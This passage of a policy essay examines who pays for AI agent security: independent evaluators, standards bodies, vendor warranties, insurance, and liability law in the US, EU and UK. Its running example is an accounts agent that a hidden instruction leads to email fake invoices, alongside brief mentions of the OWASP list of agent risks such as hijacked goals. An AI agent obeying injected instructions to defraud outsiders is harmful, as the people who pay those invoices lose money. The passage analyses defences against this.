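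Donated money also keeps an assessor from depending on the companies it assesses. Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company. But donors have priorities too. METR's donors are mostly worried about catastrophes, and a charity is unlikely to pay for a shared database of duplicate payments.

An assessor with deep access also becomes a target. METR disclosed two security incidents earlier this year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

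Governments have also paid for free tools. The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, its software for testing models, in 2024, and anyone can use and change it. Such tools lower the cost of testing, but someone still has to decide to run the tests and publish the results.

### Standards and open-source bodies

Vendors pay for some controls they can't sell. The Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, Block and OpenAI helped set up under the Linux Foundation in December 2025, now maintains MCP. Nobody can charge for the protocol, but each member sells something that becomes more useful as it spreads, because model developers get more tools for their agents and gateway vendors get more agents to control. The clearest example of a safety improvement from this arrangement is the July revision, which put tool names where a gateway can read them.

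Software companies donate products for similar reasons. The Agent Security Index notes that the foundation has hosted agentgateway, an open-source gateway, since June. Solo.io started the gateway and sells a commercial version. Neutral hosting reassures customers that no single vendor can withdraw the free edition, and some of them will eventually pay for support.

A standards body will probably fill the gaps that its members can profit from filling. Identity vendors would gain from a standard way to cancel an agent's authority across companies, because they could sell products that use it. No member sells protection for people who receive fake invoices, so a standard for that would need some other sponsor.

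OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common web security flaws, published a top ten list of agent risks in December 2025. Volunteers write such lists, and security vendors help sponsor the work. The entries include hijacked goals, misused tools, abused privileges and insecure communication between agents. A shared list helps buyers ask better questions and gives vendors headings to advertise under. The entries describe how an agent goes wrong but don't specify who gets hurt, so a product could cover all ten without doing anything specific for outsiders. There seems to be no public evidence on whether companies that follow the list have fewer incidents.

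In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper for comment on how existing identity standards could apply to AI agents, including how to link an agent's actions to the person who authorised them. The paper is relevant to the second gap, but it contains questions and a proposed project, not a working control. NIST usually builds demonstration projects like this with products that vendors lend it. Vendors have a reason to take part because the published guide shows their products working, but this may also steer the project towards what they already sell.

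### Warranties and insurance

A vendor could show confidence in its product by promising to pay when it fails. A warranty costs the vendor less the better its product works, whereas a certificate costs the same for a good product as for a bad one. Woods and Moore, in *Cyber warranties*, examined 15 warranties for security products to see whether vendors were showing confidence this way. Ten promised only to repair or replace a faulty product. The other five covered some consequences of an attack, with limits from $10,000 to $5 million, and one of the five paid only for ransoms.

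None of the 15 warranties covered liability to third parties. If a guardrail with one of these warranties missed a hidden instruction and the agent then emailed fake invoices, customers who paid the invoices would get nothing from the vendor.

The warranties also had wide exclusions. A backup provider excluded breaches caused by weak or stolen passwords, and a firm that reviewed source code excluded attacks through flaws that weren't already known. A guardrail vendor could similarly guarantee its product only against attacks that appear on a published list. Woods and Moore concluded that the warranties transferred too little risk to fix the market, but had one benefit, which was that the fine print showed what each vendor was unwilling to promise. Their study predates today's agents, and some vendors may now offer more.

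Liability insurance can protect outsiders because it pays people the customer has harmed. Insurers also have a reason to demand good controls before they sell a policy, and their claims records could become a private version of the missing incident database. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a startup working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, introduced a policy that covers losses from malfunctioning AI tools, including third-party claims.

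Other insurers are pulling back. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. They have little data for setting prices, and a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. No public figures show whether insured agents do less harm than uninsured ones. Companies also won't pay much to insure against losses they aren't legally liable for, so coverage for harm to outsiders depends largely on liability law.

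### How liability creates a buyer

Liability creates demand by making a buyer pay for outsiders' losses. In the earlier example of a control against fake invoices, moving about half of the customers' losses onto the companies was enough to make the control profitable. In practice, only some victims will discover what happened, prove it and claim. If each company loses €200 a year itself and ends up refunding a share p of its customers' €3,800, it will pay up to

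w = €200 + p × €3,800

If victims recover only a fifth of their losses, w is €960. After resellers take half, the vendor earns €480,000 from 1,000 buyers, less than half its €1 million cost. Liability therefore works better when agents leave good records and victims can claim cheaply.

Small losses are the hardest to recover. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, cites a Washington Post columnist whose AI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs. Hardly anyone would sue over $31, even if a million people had each lost that much. The group's report argues for combining quick relief for victims with deterrence and market-based approaches.

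The result also depends on who has to pay. Suppose one developer's model runs in all 1,000 companies and the law makes the developer refund the customers' full €3.8 million. The developer has a strong reason to spend €1 million on a control, and no reseller takes half. But the developer doesn't know each company's bank account number, so it might have to build a much blunter control than the simple comparison, such as a ban on sending invoices without approval. The companies, which could make the comparison cheaply, would still have only €200 a year at stake.

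### Proposals in the United States

The SAFE AI Act, the most ambitious American proposal, takes this approach. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, which could help where only developers hold the relevant data. According to the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would also require incident reporting, create civil penalties, and leave stronger state laws in place.

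The bill was still a discussion draft in early December, and one of its three sponsors was a Republican. Most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next Congress.

Other drafts divide liability differently. Wu (2026) reported in October, in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A Senate draft from March, summarised by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, would impose a duty of care on developers and on the companies that deploy AI. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has written a model bill that would hold developers, distributors and deployers liable together, each in proportion to its contribution to the harm. It would also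 cancel contracts in which a frontier developer shifts its liability onto other businesses. Sharing liability seems better suited to the fake invoices, because it gives the company with the account number a reason to use it.

Passing any of these will be difficult. California's AI safety law of 2025 passed only after legislators dropped its liability provisions, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened it. The law does require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but these are severe events, such as a loss of control that injures someone, and don't include a double payment.

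Existing law provides some liability. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. But that customer had a contract with the airline, and a stranger with a purely financial loss usually has a harder case.

### Duties in force in Europe

The European Union has more rules in force, but few apply to an accounts agent. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that these duties depend on a model's computing power and capabilities as well as its use. The Act's separate list of high-risk uses doesn't include paying invoices.

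Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has also required makers of connected products, including much software, to tell the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. These reports help with attacks but not with an agent's own mistakes, and they go to the authorities before anyone else.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. People will be able to claim for injuries, damaged property and destroyed private data without proving that the maker was careless. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or claims by businesses, so nobody could use it to recover money paid on a fake invoice. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

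A European payments rule may do more to protect the accounts agent than any of the AI laws. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check, free of charge, whether the name on a transfer matches the account number, and warn the payer if it doesn't. If the thief's account isn't in the printing firm's name, the company should get a warning before it sends the €4,200. The banks already had the data, and a regulation closed the gap by making them use it. But a business can opt out of the check when it submits payments in a batch, and the warning won't stop a payment if the agent is free to ignore it.

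Britain has gone further by shifting the loss from victims to banks. Since October 2024, banks there have had to refund up to £85,000 to most individuals and small businesses whom fraudsters trick into making a payment. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so the receiving bank, which holds the fraudster's account, now has a direct reason to look for such accounts, although it has no contract with the victim.

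### Buying for compliance

The usual objection to rules is that companies buy whatever satisfies an inspector, as they did under the card companies' firewall rule. The White House agreement has this weakness, because a developer can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor before the auditor has examined anything. Requirements to own a guardrail or keep logs would have the same weakness.

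Liability is less vulnerable because it depends on harm, not purchases, but a company asked in court whether it took reasonable care will still want to show that it bought what everyone else bought. That would strengthen the "best practices" that Grigg described, whether or not they work. Under the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, courts would have to consider human control mechanisms, security protocols and testing before release, and lawyers could easily turn those into a checklist.

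Strict liability removes this defence because the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) takes this approach, but only for catastrophic harm from frontier models, so it wouldn't help someone who had paid a fake invoice. Under strict liability, developers might also withdraw useful agents, or charge more for them, because of harm they had no practical way to prevent.

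Liability can also make the incident gap worse, because a company that publishes a detailed account of its agent's mistake may be creating evidence for a lawsuit. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that thorough records can instead help a careful developer show that it acted responsibly. That argument is more convincing for companies that were in fact careful. American aviation deals with the problem by separating error reporting from enforcement. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collects confidential reports of mistakes from pilots and others, and the regulator generally won't penalise a pilot for an accidental violation reported within ten days. Crashes and crimes aren't protected, so victims can still sue.
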